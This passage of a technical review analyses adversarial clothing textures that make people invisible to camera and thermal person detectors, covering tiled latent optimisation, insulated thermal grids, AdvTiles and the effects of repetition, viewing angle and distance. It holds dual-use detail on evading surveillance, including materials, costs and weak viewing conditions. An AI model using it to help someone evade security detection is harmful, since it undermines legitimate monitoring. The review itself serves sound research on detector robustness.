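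Even where this conclusion holds in full, the same distribution everywhere means only that a strong patch is equally likely at every location, not that every patch is strong. A long piece of cloth made from random input will have strong and weak stretches. The distribution p itself gives some probability to weak patches, and the generator only approximates p.

### Optimising a latent tile

In the second stage, Hu and colleagues freeze the generator's weights and optimise the latent variable instead of leaving it to chance. A latent grid large enough for a bolt of cloth would be as difficult to optimise as a large picture, so they optimise a tile of 4 by 4 cells and repeat it. Each cell has 128 numbers, so the tile has 2,048, less than a hundredth of what the pixel tile needed.

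Each step works like toroidal cropping on pixels, applied to the latent grid:

1. Draw a random starting cell in the 4 by 4 tile.
2. Read off a grid of 9 by 9 cells from there, wrapping round at the edges of the tile.
3. Run the frozen generator to turn the grid into a patch.
4. Paste the patch onto people, run the detector, and change the 2,048 numbers to lower the mean energy.

The objective no longer includes the information term, because variety is no longer needed. The window is wider than the tile, so its 81 cells contain only 16 different ones, each appearing four to nine times. Every training patch therefore includes the complete tile and all its joins.

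There are also only 16 possible starting cells, so a few dozen draws will normally cover them all. The pixel version had 90,000 positions and could sample only a few at each step. Positions between two latent cells occur only when a program crops or places the finished pattern at a finer offset, as in the digital test, which crops the texture at random.

After the optimisation, Hu and colleagues repeat the latent tile enough times to cover the cloth and run the generator once over the whole grid. Each pixel near a join depends on latent cells on both sides, so the generator blends the copies together, which would not happen if the same image tile were printed side by side. If each latent cell corresponds to 36 pixels, the printed pattern repeats every 144 pixels.

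Jetchev and colleagues described this way of making a seamless tile in 2016, using random noise instead of optimised numbers. Their five-layer generator enlarges its input 32 times. For a seamless image 320 pixels wide, it needs 10 latent cells plus 4 more that repeat the first 4, which gives an output 448 pixels wide. Cutting 64 pixels from each side removes the area affected by zero padding and leaves a 320-pixel tile that repeats without a seam.

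### Does the argument survive the second stage?

The argument for equal distributions assumes independent random numbers. Repeating a latent tile breaks this assumption, because each cell is identical to the one four cells further on. The generator was never given such grids in the first stage, when every cell was drawn independently.

The generator of Jetchev and colleagues could draw individual letters from a sample of text but could not set them in straight rows, because distant parts of its output were independent of each other. Bergmann, Jetchev and Vollgraf (2017) solved this in *Learning Texture Manifolds with the Periodic Spatial GAN* by adding sine waves to the generator's independent noise. The generator could then reproduce a honeycomb over large areas, but the texture was no longer stationary. They describe it as cyclostationary, which means that its statistics recur with a fixed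 period instead of being the same everywhere.

Optimisation takes TC-EGA further from the assumptions. Once the program has found the best 2,048 numbers, the latent tile is no longer random. Its values need not resemble draws from a normal distribution, since the objective has no term that keeps them close to that distribution. The texture is a single fixed picture that repeats exactly, so two crops one period apart are identical. Two crops half a period apart are different pictures, and one may work better than the other.

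The theorem therefore supports the cloth made from random input, but not the repeated tile, which performs best. The repeated tile has more direct support, because toroidal cropping measures the detector's response at every latent position, including the joins, and lowers the average. Some positions could still be weak, but the test on random crops and the shifting experiment described earlier are evidence against large gaps.

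### What each stage contributes

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on YOLOv2, always applying random crops of the pattern to the Inria photographs. The table groups their AP figures by whether the pattern was optimised directly as pixels or produced by the generator, and by whether the tile was optimised with toroidal cropping.

| | Pixels | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| No optimised tile | 0.963 (random colours) | 0.470 |
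| Tile optimised by toroidal cropping | 0.664 | 0.362 |

The generator alone, fed with random numbers, reached an AP of 0.470. The second stage, which searches for a latent tile, lowered it by 0.108 to 0.362. Replacing the pixel tile with a generated one had lowered the AP by 0.302, so most of the attack's strength comes from the generator, even though the method is named after toroidal cropping.

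Hu and colleagues don't explain why the generator helps so much. One likely reason is that all positions share its weights, so a correction learned from one patch changes every patch the generator makes, whereas a correction to a pixel changes only that pixel. Another is that 2,048 numbers fed through a trained network can only produce patterns of a kind that already tends to fool the detector, so the search starts with useful patterns and can't move far towards noise.

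The reliability of the 0.108 gap is harder to judge because the paper gives one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs. As a rough guide, the original print of the cardboard patch and a fresh copy made with the same code differed by 0.026. The gain from the second stage is about four times as large, so it is probably real. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the full method's texture is optimised and repeats, while the generator-only texture is random and does not repeat. Testing a fixed, optimised latent grid without repetition would have shown how much of the gain comes from optimisation alone.

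### A tile of warm and cold squares

Thermal cameras record heat, so printed colours have no effect, and the tile's designer can only choose which parts of the garment let body heat through. In the 20 by 20 grid that Zhu and colleagues designed for *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, white squares stand for normal surface temperature and black squares for insulation. The pattern therefore consists of 400 yes-or-no choices and looks somewhat like a QR code.

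Gradient descent cannot make such decisions directly, because it works by small changes and a square cannot become slightly more insulated. Zhu and colleagues use a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Each square has a probability π₀ of being black and π₁ of being white, and these probabilities are what the program adjusts. At every step it draws two random numbers u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1 for the square and converts them to noise:

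g = −log(−log u)

The brightness of the square is then

y₁ = exp((g₁ + log π₁)/t) / [exp((g₀ + log π₀)/t) + exp((g₁ + log π₁)/t)]

where t is a constant called the temperature, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1. Take a square with π₀ = 0.3 and π₁ = 0.7. If both random numbers are 0.5, the noise cancels out and y₁ is 0.9998, practically white. If u₀ is 0.9 instead, the noise favours black and y₁ is about 0.00003. Over many steps the square comes out nearly black about 30% of the time and nearly white the rest.

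The brightness is always close to 0 or 1, as it will be on the real garment, but it still varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the program can use backpropagation to adjust them. With t = 1, the first of these cases would give a grey of 0.7, which no insulating material could reproduce. For the finished pattern, the program rounds each value to black or white.

Zhu and colleagues add a second term to the detector's score, the average probability of black, because insulation costs money and makes a garment less breathable. The term has a mild effect. Without it, 52.0% of the squares were black and the AP of YOLOv3 fell by 89.2% in digital tests. At the weight they chose, 47.3% were black and AP fell by 87.7%. At ten times that weight, 44.3% were black and AP fell by 87.2%.

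Their random cuts from a sheet of repeated tiles sample positions almost as evenly as toroidal cropping does. The sheet is 100 squares wide, so if the cuts follow the grid, a piece of the largest size, 30 squares, can start in 71 places along it. Of the 20 possible offsets within the tile, 11 come up four times and 9 come up three times, so some positions get a third more training than others. Toroidal cropping would have made the counts equal, but the difference is too small to matter much.

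The program pastes each piece onto a person at 10% to 30% of the person's height, in proportion to the piece's width in squares. Each square therefore covers about 1% of the person's height, and a wider piece shows more of the pattern at the same scale.

Zhu and colleagues compared five materials for the clothing: two ordinary fabrics, two insulating tapes and aerogel, a very light, porous solid. Aerogel insulated well and remained stable over time. They printed the pattern on a cloth 1.5 metres square, had a tailor sew it into a garment, and stuck blocks of aerogel onto the black squares. One garment cost less than 50 US dollars to make, including materials.

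Five volunteers then turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, wearing each of four kinds of clothing. The table compares the fall in YOLOv3's AP in these tests with the fall in the digital tests.

| Clothing | Fall in AP, digital | Fall in AP, real garment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised grid | 87.7% | 64.6% |
| Random grid | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Fully insulated | 30.1% | 22.8% |
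| Ordinary | not tested | 4.0% |

All the real garments were less effective than their digital versions, but the random grid lost half its effect and the optimised grid only about a quarter. Optimisation accounted for more than half of the fall in AP on real people, compared with about a third in the digital tests. The digital result therefore looks less like a general weakness of thermal detectors to checkered patterns. The control with full insulation also shows that hiding heat is not enough to evade detection.

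Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, criticise this design in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* because the flat simulation differs considerably from a garment on a body and insulation stuck on the outside looks strange. Making the clothing also took seven people more than 15 days, so the low cost of the 2022 garment does not reflect the labour involved.

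Their new design has no repeating unit. It places 36 aerogel squares, each 6 centimetres wide, on the inside of an ordinary coat. A program optimises the position and angle of each square on a 3D model of the garment, adjusting 108 numbers in total. Against the newer detector YOLOv9, the coat hid its wearer in 80.1% of indoor images and 76.9% of outdoor ones, compared with 26.5% and 23.0% for squares placed at random. These are success rates at one confidence threshold, so they cannot be compared with the AP figures for the grid. The layout is specific to one coat, with 12 squares on the front, 12 on the back and 6 on each side, so a tailor could not cut it from a roll of fabric.

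## What repetition costs in attack strength

A program can fit each part of a single coat's pattern to one place on the body, but it can't do this for a roll of fabric. The fabric's pattern should therefore be weaker than a patch of the same size that the camera always sees whole, and a short proof confirms this for the average crop. But a repeating pattern also covers much more of the body than a patch, and in most tests of whole garments the extra area outweighs the loss in strength.

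### Why the best patch sets the limit

Suppose a crop of the texture and a patch are both squares m pixels wide. For any such square Q, let J(Q) be the detector's confidence in the wearer after the program pastes Q onto them, averaged over many photographs. Let Q* be the best possible patch, the one with the lowest J, and let C(a, b) be the crop that starts at row a and column b of the texture.

1. Every crop C(a, b) is a square of m by m pixels, so it is itself a patch. No patch has a lower J than Q*, so J(C(a, b)) ≥ J(Q*).
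2. This holds at every position, and an average of numbers that are all at least J(Q*) is also at least J(Q*).

Therefore

mean of J(C(a, b)) over all positions ≥ J(Q*)

A repeating texture is as strong on average as the best patch only if every crop of it is as strong as that patch. Suppose the best patch lowers the detector's confidence to 0.10, and the texture's four possible crops lower it to 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The texture's average is then 0.175, even though one crop matches the best patch.

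The crop and the patch must have the same size and position on the body, and the same limits on colour and smoothness. The inequality holds exactly for measures that average over photographs, such as mean confidence and ASR. AP ranks the boxes from all photographs together, so for AP the inequality is only a guide.

The proof doesn't require the texture to repeat. A cloth that never repeated would lose as much attack strength if the tailor cut it anywhere, because the loss comes from the pattern's unknown position. Repetition can weaken the attack further by limiting the choice of patterns, since a block of small tiles is one of many large tiles that could fill the same space. A program may still fail to find a better large tile, as it did with the 900-pixel picture.

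The proof also does not show how large the loss is. Plain grey cloth looks the same in every crop, so random placement does not weaken it, but it is a weak attack. A strong pattern needs some structure, and that structure has to remain effective under every shift.

### How large the measured gap is

On random crops, Hu and colleagues' generated texture had an AP of 0.362, which is 0.010 worse than the whole cardboard patch at 0.352. That gap is smaller than the 0.026 difference between the original patch and its fresh copy.

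The inequality compares the texture with the best possible patch, but the cardboard patch is only a good one from 2019. A stronger patch would widen the gap, so this result doesn't show that crop robustness reduces attack strength only slightly.

Hu and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison with their own generator, but they report no such test. They repeated 16 latent cells to fill its input grid. They could instead have optimised all 81 cells, or 10,368 numbers, for one patch that always appears whole. The possible grids would include every repeated grid, so the best result would be at least as strong as with repetition.

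The gap is much larger for patterns optimised directly as pixels. The toroidal tile scored 0.664 and the fresh cardboard patch scored 0.378, although the two methods also differ in crop size and in the score they are optimised to lower.

In a test on real clothing, three people wearing printed T-shirts turned in a circle in front of a camera. Repeated copies of the cardboard patch and of Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern fooled YOLOv2 more than the single originals did, although repetition had weakened both in the digital test. The digital test held the area constant, but the shirt test did not.

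### The gain from covering more of the body

*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) measured the effect of patch size on eight test images. No patch smaller than 60 by 60 pixels exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. At 100 by 100 pixels, which is 5.78% of the image, ASR exceeded 90%, and larger patches added little. Each patch was compared with a white one of the same size in the same place, so covering part of the object doesn't explain the rise. But a larger patch also has more pixels to optimise, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of area.

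In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) argues that size is the main reason published attacks have become more successful. The first experiment used two patches optimised against YOLOv2, each printed on T-shirts at two sizes. One person wore each shirt 2 metres from a phone camera for about six seconds, turning roughly 20 degrees to each side, giving about 200 frames per shirt. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer.

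| Patch size in training, relative to the person's box | Printed at 35 × 25 cm | Printed at 25 × 19 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 22% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% |

A shirt with a checkerboard scored 0%. Printing the patch in the top row at a little over half the area roughly halved its success. But the change in training size mattered more. The patch trained at 30% and printed small did much better than the one trained at 20% and printed large, which goes against the paper's title.

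The second experiment optimised a small square tile for repetition. The program shrank the tile to 5% of the size of an average person's box, repeated it across the whole photograph, and kept the pattern only where people wore clothes. It then applied the corrections from all the copies to the one tile. Because the program never lined the tiles up with the body, each wearer showed the pattern at a different offset, which has much the same effect as toroidal cropping.

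Niederhut had this pattern printed over an entire shirt in 8 by 8 centimetre squares. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of frames, and its average confidence fell to 0.05, against 0.33 for the best single patch. A lone patch trained at 20% of the box had failed, so a small element can apparently work once it fills the shirt. But this shirt differed from the earlier ones in area, repetition and training all at once. The result also comes from one wearer and one short video, whose frames are far from independent.

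The print's position on the body also matters. Hu and colleagues made different garments from the same kind of texture and measured an mASR of 0.771 for a T-shirt, 0.893 for a dress and 0.287 for a skirt. Random colours gave 0.092. They attribute the differences to area, which fits the dress, but the skirt could equally have scored low because it leaves the upper body uncovered.

*DTA* (2022), a method for designing vehicle camouflage, repeats its pattern partly so that it looks more similar from different viewing angles. The painter also doesn't have to match each part of the pattern to a particular part of the car.

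### AdvTiles: many tiles, no fixed period

A print can cover a whole garment without repeating at regular intervals. AdvTiles, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, builds a camouflage print for a shirt and trousers from 76 different tiles. A tile here is a building block, not a unit that repeats at a fixed interval. The program divides the flat image that wraps around the clothes into a grid and chooses one 64-by-64-pixel tile for each cell.

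A formula draws each tile using a small set of camouflage colours. The program adjusts the positions and relative sizes of the coloured regions, the sharpness of their borders and the waviness of their outlines, rather than setting individual pixels. Edge labels determine which tiles fit together.

To choose the layout, the program keeps a score for every tile in every cell. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them to probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax technique that also designed the thermal grid:

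P = softmax((Z + g) / τ)

Z contains the scores, g is the noise and τ is the temperature, which falls during the optimisation. The texture uses only the tile with the highest probability. This choice has no useful gradient, so backpropagation uses the gradient of a blend of the tiles in the proportions P, a substitution called the "straight-through" estimator.

If three tiles have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0 in a cell and τ is 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cell shows only the first tile, but training adjusts all three scores in proportion to their influence on the blend. If the second tile would have lowered the detector's confidence further, its score rises, and it may replace the first tile at a later step.

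Four terms make up the objective: the detector's score, the penalty for mismatched labels, the penalty for colour jumps at seams, and a diversity loss. The diversity loss is

1 − (entropy of tile use) / log 76

The penalty is 0 when all 76 tiles appear equally often and 1 when a single tile fills the whole garment. Ten tiles used equally often would give 0.47. The objective therefore penalises the simplest kind of repetition. The same tile can still occur many times, but its neighbours may differ each time, and the print need not repeat at a fixed interval.

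Wang and colleagues optimise the texture on a virtual person. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and blends them into an image for any camera position. They freeze the body's shape and everything except the clothing, so the detector's gradient changes only the tiles and their layout. They then relight the figure and place it in street scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset. An image-editing model produced sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions of 912 scenes, and the researchers reserved 1,216 of the resulting 3,648 for testing.

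Each tile in AdvTiles has a fixed place on the shirt or trousers, as in the non-repeating texture of Zhang and colleagues. A high score is therefore not evidence that cloth a tailor can cut anywhere would be effective. The older patterns that Wang and colleagues repeated for comparison are more relevant evidence.

### Before and after tiling

Wang and colleagues tested five earlier attacks on YOLOv5 in the simulated scenes, both with each pattern in its original form and with it repeated periodically over all the clothing. AdvPatch is the cardboard patch, and AdvTexture is the texture of Hu and colleagues. NatPatch is made with an image generator so that it looks like a natural picture, T-SEA is designed to transfer better between detectors, and AdvReal is a recent patch for security testing. The table gives ASR in percent.

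| Pattern | Original form | Repeated over the clothing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 62.1 ± 1.0 | 49.5 |
| NatPatch | 37.7 ± 0.7 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 29.0 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1 ± 1.8 | 96.9 ± 1.3 | 57.8 |
| T-SEA | 41.2 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 1.4 | 53.4 |
| AdvReal | 72.5 ± 0.8 | 97.2 ± 0.7 | 24.7 |

AdvTiles reached 97.5 ± 0.3, and a random camouflage print reached 12.8 ± 2.4. Repetition improved every pattern by at least 24 points. The random print also covered all the clothing, so covering the body with a busy pattern isn't enough to produce these gains. The original cardboard patch did no better than random camouflage.

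AdvTexture's score of 39.1 is misleading because its inventors designed the texture to cover whole garments. The repeated version is much closer to how they use it.

AdvTiles has no clear lead over the best repeated patterns. It beats AdvReal by 0.3 points and AdvTexture by 0.6, well within the reported errors. Wang and colleagues' results for their default settings vary by more than that. Those settings gave the highest ASR in the experiments on tile size and tile number, about 93.8% in one and 91.5% in the other, but the main result is 97.5%. Even if shorter training explains the lower figures, a 0.3-point lead means little.

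The AdvTiles paper also doesn't mention re-optimising the older patterns for YOLOv5. If the comparison used the published versions, some of them were tested on a detector they weren't optimised for, while AdvTiles was tested on the one it was trained on.

The size of the visible area probably explains why T-SEA and AdvReal succeeded while repeated patches did poorly in the equal-area tests. A crop as wide as the tile almost never contains a complete copy, but a flat strip of cloth twice as wide always does. A strip 40 centimetres wide contains at least four complete columns of 8-centimetre tiles. If the copies on the virtual clothes were small enough, several whole patches were visible to the detector from most directions, even though the patches had not been trained to work in pieces.

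### Distance and angle, without the repeated rivals

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by distance and viewing angle, but included the older patterns only in their original form. The table shows ASR in percent for AdvTiles, random camouflage and AdvReal, the strongest of the original patches in the main test.

| Condition | AdvTiles | AdvReal, not repeated | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
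| 3 m away | 95.9 | 82.7 | 16.8 |
| 6 m away | 93.0 | 54.9 | 30.1 |
| 9 m away | 60.8 | 39.5 | 32.2 |
| Seen from the front | 98.3 | 80.8 | 24.0 |
| Seen from the side (90°) | 96.1 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Vertical angle of 30° | 88.9 | 49.5 | 16.4 |

AdvTiles scored at least 95% at every horizontal angle tested. But part of its advantage over AdvReal in these conditions comes from covering more of the body. Repeating AdvReal over the clothing raised its overall score by 24.7 points, and the repeated version might well have matched AdvTiles here.

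The simulated detector was also unreliable in some of these views, missing nearly half the figures in random camouflage at 90 degrees. These results are also hard to combine with the main comparison, because the two tests must have used different conditions. Random camouflage has an overall ASR of 12.8% in the main comparison but a higher ASR at every distance and angle here. AdvCaT, an earlier non-repeating camouflage print, drops from 73.6% overall to 65.2% or less at every distance.

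Wang and colleagues had their print made into clothing for a physical test. It hid its wearer more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while results for the AdvCaT clothing varied widely and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The comparison did not include a repeated pattern. They report an average ASR of 86.2% across several detectors. A print optimised for YOLOv8 reached 97.2% on FCOS, a detector of a different design, but only 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26.

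### Missed people and misplaced boxes

Part of the gain from repetition may come from how researchers count a miss. Most studies count an attack as successful even when the detector draws a person box, if that box overlaps the wearer too little. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, the paper that introduced AdvCaT. They covered virtual clothes with repeated versions of earlier patterns, ran Faster R-CNN and varied the overlap (IoU) a box needs to count as a detection. The table gives ASR in percent, to one decimal place.

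| Pattern | IoU above 0.01 | IoU above 0.1 | IoU above 0.3 | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 1.4 | 21.7 | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| AdvPatch, repeated | 69.3 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 86.0 |
| NatPatch, repeated | 42.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 67.4 |
| AdvCaT | 95.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Random camouflage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture looks almost perfect, but at 0.1 it is less effective than the repeated cardboard patch. The differences between columns show that in about 65% of images, the best box around the wearer of AdvTexture had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3. A box that encloses a person with an IoU of 0.2 has five times the area of the true box. Anyone watching the screen would still see that the detector had found somebody, and software that only counts people would still count the wearer.

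Boxes on bystanders can't explain these results, because they would also have lowered AdvCaT's score, which stayed at 95.2% even at the loosest threshold. Much of AdvTexture's measured strength on this detector therefore comes from the detector misplacing the box, which the usual ASR counts the same as missing the person.

The same texture seems to behave differently on YOLOv5, where the detector apparently missed most wearers but drew no more wrong boxes than it did for random camouflage. Wang and colleagues report 3.1% recall and 63.4% precision for the repeated AdvTexture. These figures imply about 31 correct boxes and 18 wrong ones per 1,000 wearers, compared with about 20 wrong ones for random camouflage.

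The same calculation gives about 300 wrong boxes for the repeated AdvReal and about 75 for AdvTiles. The AdvTiles estimate is rough because its precision of 24.8% has an error of 10.9 points. Wang and colleagues rightly point out that AdvReal causes many false detections while AdvTiles mainly suppresses boxes, but by this measure the older repeated texture suppressed boxes with even fewer wrong ones. Wrong boxes may lie on the wearer or elsewhere in the scene, and precision alone can't distinguish the two.

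### Separating area, repetition and optimisation

Comparisons between a patch and a fully printed garment usually change at once how much of the body the print covers, whether it repeats, and the method used to optimise it.

The clearest evidence is for the effect of optimisation. Zhang and colleagues covered a virtual person's shirt and trousers with a non-repeating texture. Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52 out of 100 when the texture was random and 0.03 when it was optimised. The covered area was the same in both cases, so optimisation made the whole difference. The matching experiment for a repeating print would rearrange small blocks within the tile while keeping the tile's size, its colours and the covered area the same. Any remaining effect would come from the colours and the regular repetition, and the drop in attack strength would measure what the optimised arrangement contributes.

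The effect of training for random positions needs a separate test. One run would optimise a patch in a fixed position and another would optimise a tile of the same size with toroidal cropping, both with the same detector, score and number of steps. Printing both results as repeating patterns at the same scale would show how much the crop training adds to attack strength on a whole garment. The results for the repeated T-SEA and AdvReal patches suggest that it may add less there than in equal-area crops.

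To isolate the effect of area, researchers would print one crop-robust texture on a growing share of the clothing, leaving the rest plain and keeping the pattern's scale fixed. They would also test a random texture in the same places to measure the effect of covering alone. The position of the printed part would have to vary too, or a skirt and a T-shirt of equal area would again produce different results for unknown reasons.

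Zhang and colleagues came close to this with single patches. They made the sides up to 1.5 times as long, and so the area up to 2.25 times as large, but kept the resolution at 300 by 300 pixels so that the number of values to optimise stayed the same. Their detector had a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Patches optimised without regard to the defence gained little from the extra size, and AP stayed above 60%. Patches optimised against the defended detector became much stronger as they grew, until the defence gave no significant protection. Extra area therefore seems to strengthen a suitable pattern but do little for an unsuitable one.

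Repetition is the least tested of the three. An experiment to test it would always cover the whole garment and vary only the period, from a few centimetres up to a single picture that fills the garment. Each version would need training until its score stopped improving, because large pictures do badly when undertrained. The researchers would then test each print in its intended position and again after random shifts. In the intended position, the best non-repeating picture can't be weaker than the best repeating one, since a repeated pattern is one of the pictures that could fill the garment. Random shifts should weaken the repeating print less, and a designer would want to know the period at which it overtakes the non-repeating picture.

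None of the studies described here ran this experiment. It would also need harder conditions than those in which AdvTiles and the best repeated patterns all score about 97%, because scores that high leave little room for a difference. At 9 metres, where AdvTiles falls to 60.8%, an effect of repetition in either direction could show up.

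## Viewing angle, distance and occlusion

A camera's view of a garment changes when the wearer turns, walks away or steps behind something, and repetition helps with only some of these changes. To see which, let T(u, v) be the colour of the cloth u centimetres to the right of a fixed point and v centimetres below it. If a piece of cloth is small and nearly flat, its colour at position (x, y) in the picture is approximately

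T(ax + by + s, cx + dy + t)

The numbers s and t determine which part of the cloth appears, while a, b, c and d determine scale, rotation and foreshortening, which is the narrowing of a surface seen at a slant. When the wearer moves twice as far away, a and d double, because each pixel covers twice as much cloth in both directions. When the surface turns 60 degrees to one side, only a doubles, and the print looks half as wide. When the wearer leans sideways, b and c become nonzero.

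Repetition and toroidal cropping handle the shifts s and t, but not the other four numbers. For example, no shift can undo a 10% enlargement of a tile.

Robustness to scale, rotation and foreshortening therefore has to come from the random changes made during training. Hu and colleagues list scale, contrast, brightness, noise and spline wrinkles, but don't mention rotation, which Thys and colleagues had included. Rotation matters on clothing because a raised arm can turn the print on a sleeve by 90 degrees while the print on the chest stays upright. *VFACamou* (2026) points out that most physical attacks are designed for rigid or barely deformable objects and carry over poorly to people, whose appearance changes with pose and clothing.

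### A wearer who turns round

When someone turns on the spot, the pattern on a garment that goes all the way round the body mostly shifts sideways in the camera's view. If the torso is modelled as an upright cylinder with a radius of 15 cm, a 30-degree turn moves the cloth facing the camera sideways by about 8 cm. Cloth comes into view at one edge of the outline and disappears at the other. The foreshortening stays the same throughout, strong at the edges and absent in the middle.

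A single patch does much worse than a repeating texture on a cylinder 30 cm across. If the patch is 30 cm wide, it covers about 25 cm of the cylinder's width seen from the front and only 7 cm seen from the side.

Hu and colleagues tested this with three volunteers, who wore each garment and turned slowly in a full circle 2 metres from a camera fixed 1.38 metres above the ground. Each volunteer was filmed once in a laboratory room and once on a brick walkway. The researchers took 32 frames from each of the six videos, or 192 per garment, and marked the true bounding boxes by hand.

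The cardboard patch and the T-shirt pattern, each printed once on a shirt, worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. Repeated over the shirt, both patterns had some effect from many directions, but their mASR stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. The full method's texture outperformed the other patterns at almost every angle and reached an mASR of about 1.0 from the front and back. It was weaker near 90 and 270 degrees, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the smaller area of cloth in view.

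The dip occurs from the side because real torsos are wider than they are deep, whereas a perfect cylinder would show no dip. A chest 40 cm wide and 25 cm deep shows the camera less than two thirds as much width from the side as from the front. Repeating the texture fills the visible outline but cannot enlarge it. The dip is a problem for the wearer because someone walking along a corridor is side-on to a wall camera when they are closest to it.

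The curve of mASR against angle is based on few images. If the frames were evenly spaced, they sampled each turn about every 11 degrees, so only six frames per garment show any one direction. The overall pattern of high scores at the front and back and lower scores at the sides is believable, but small differences between neighbouring angles mean little. Whether the test was indoors or outdoors seems to matter less than the angle. The YOLOv2 T-shirt had an mASR of 0.771 indoors and 0.714 outdoors, while a shirt made for Faster R-CNN did slightly better outdoors, at 0.948 compared with 0.912 indoors.

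### Cameras that look down

A camera at 1.38 metres is roughly level with an adult's chest, so this test involved almost no vertical foreshortening. Surveillance cameras usually hang much higher. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors that use infrastructure-mounted cameras, placed its test cameras 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors to reproduce their steep downward view.

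When the wearer stands 5 metres away horizontally, a camera mounted 5 metres up looks down at about 37 degrees at a chest 1.3 metres above the ground. The print then appears about a fifth shorter than it is. At a horizontal distance of 2 metres, the angle is about 62 degrees, the print appears at less than half its height, and the wearer's head and shoulders start to hide the chest. Turning round brings new cloth into view on the cylinder, but it doesn't make up for the loss here, because a garment does not cover the top of the head.

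*AdvSerial* found no significant difference in attack success between indoor and outdoor tests, and it reports the average of the two. This is mildly encouraging for attackers, but the camera's height changed along with the surroundings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

In Wang and colleagues' simulated scenes, the attack success rate of Hu and colleagues' texture fell from 54.1% at a vertical angle of 5 degrees to 30.4% at 30 degrees. A vertical surface loses only 13% of its apparent height at 30 degrees, so foreshortening alone is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the test used the pattern in its original form, and the success rate of AdvTiles, which covers the clothing, fell far less.

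A moving person passes through many of these views within seconds, so *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) optimises a print over whole movements instead of separate pictures. The method simulates how the garment moves, renders it under many cameras and lights, and combines the detector's confidence across the sequence using time-dependent weights. In digital tests, its success over whole sequences stayed high across a wide range of camera heights. This addresses a gap in the turning test, where a print can have a high average success rate over the full circle even if the detector reliably finds the wearer from the side.

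### What happens to a tile at a distance

The size of an object in a photograph follows from a simple rule:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tile 30 cm wide spans 1,000 × 0.3 / 2 = 150 pixels at 2 metres and about 43 pixels at 7 metres. Detectors usually shrink the picture before processing it. The table assumes a wearer 1.7 metres tall and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, which the detector reduces to 416 pixels.

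| Distance | Tile in the camera's picture | Tile in the detector's input | Wearer's height in the detector's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 150 pixels | 33 pixels | 184 pixels |
| 7 m | 43 pixels | 9 pixels | 53 pixels |
| 20 m | 15 pixels | 3 pixels | 18 pixels |

As the wearer moves away from the camera, the tile stays the same size relative to the wearer but loses detail. If the design is 300 by 300 pixels, each image pixel at 7 metres averages 49 design pixels. Repeating the tile doesn't restore this detail, because every copy loses the same parts.

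Repetition may even make a print less effective at long range. An exactly repeating print can't contain features wider than one tile. A picture needs at least two pixels to show one light and one dark area, so with the figures above, a 30 cm tile fades into a plain colour at about 32 metres and an 8 cm tile at about 9 metres. Finer details disappear at shorter distances. A print that doesn't repeat can include larger shapes that remain visible from farther away.

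Hu and colleagues measured the effect of distance with the YOLOv2 T-shirt. Volunteers turned in a circle at seven distances between 1.6 and 7 metres, again with 192 frames at each. The mASR was highest, 0.791, at 1.6 metres and fell to 0.257 at 7 metres. The T-shirt may account for only part of that 0.257. The paper reports no control-shirt result at 7 metres, and the detector might have scored some people poorly at that distance in any clothing.

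### Why YOLOv3 needed smaller pictures

Hu and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3 show that the wearer's size in the image matters even when the texture's detail is perfectly clear. YOLOv3 predicts boxes through three branches, for large, medium and small objects. Each branch takes its input from a different layer of the network and has further layers of its own, so an attack can suppress one branch while barely affecting another.

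The training photographs determine which of YOLOv3's branches the attack is trained to suppress. The middle branch produced 62.8% of the boxes on the Inria training images at a confidence threshold of 0.5, so the pattern was probably optimised mostly against that branch. In the physical test, the wearers stood only 2 metres away, and their boxes were too large for that branch. Hu and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before running YOLOv3, which brought the wearers closer to the sizes in the training images.

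With this adjustment, the mASR was 0.701, compared with 0.000 for random colours. The paper gives no score for full-size frames. To the detector, a halved picture looks much like one of a person standing 4 metres away, but without the extra blur that distance would add. The score is therefore evidence that the texture works against YOLOv3 at a suitable size, but it isn't an estimate for the scene as filmed, because someone running a camera would have no reason to resize the picture to suit the texture.

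Crop robustness covers every position on the cloth, but a tile trained at a narrow range of sizes can still fail when it appears larger or smaller. Training on photographs with a wider range of person sizes should help, but is difficult to do well.

### One pattern for near and far

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied distances up to 41 metres in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, because beyond that the detectors often missed people in ordinary clothes. They argue that earlier attacks failed at range partly because their training simulated distance badly. It only shrank the pattern to match a distant person's size in the image, while a real camera also alters the pattern's colours and blurs it.

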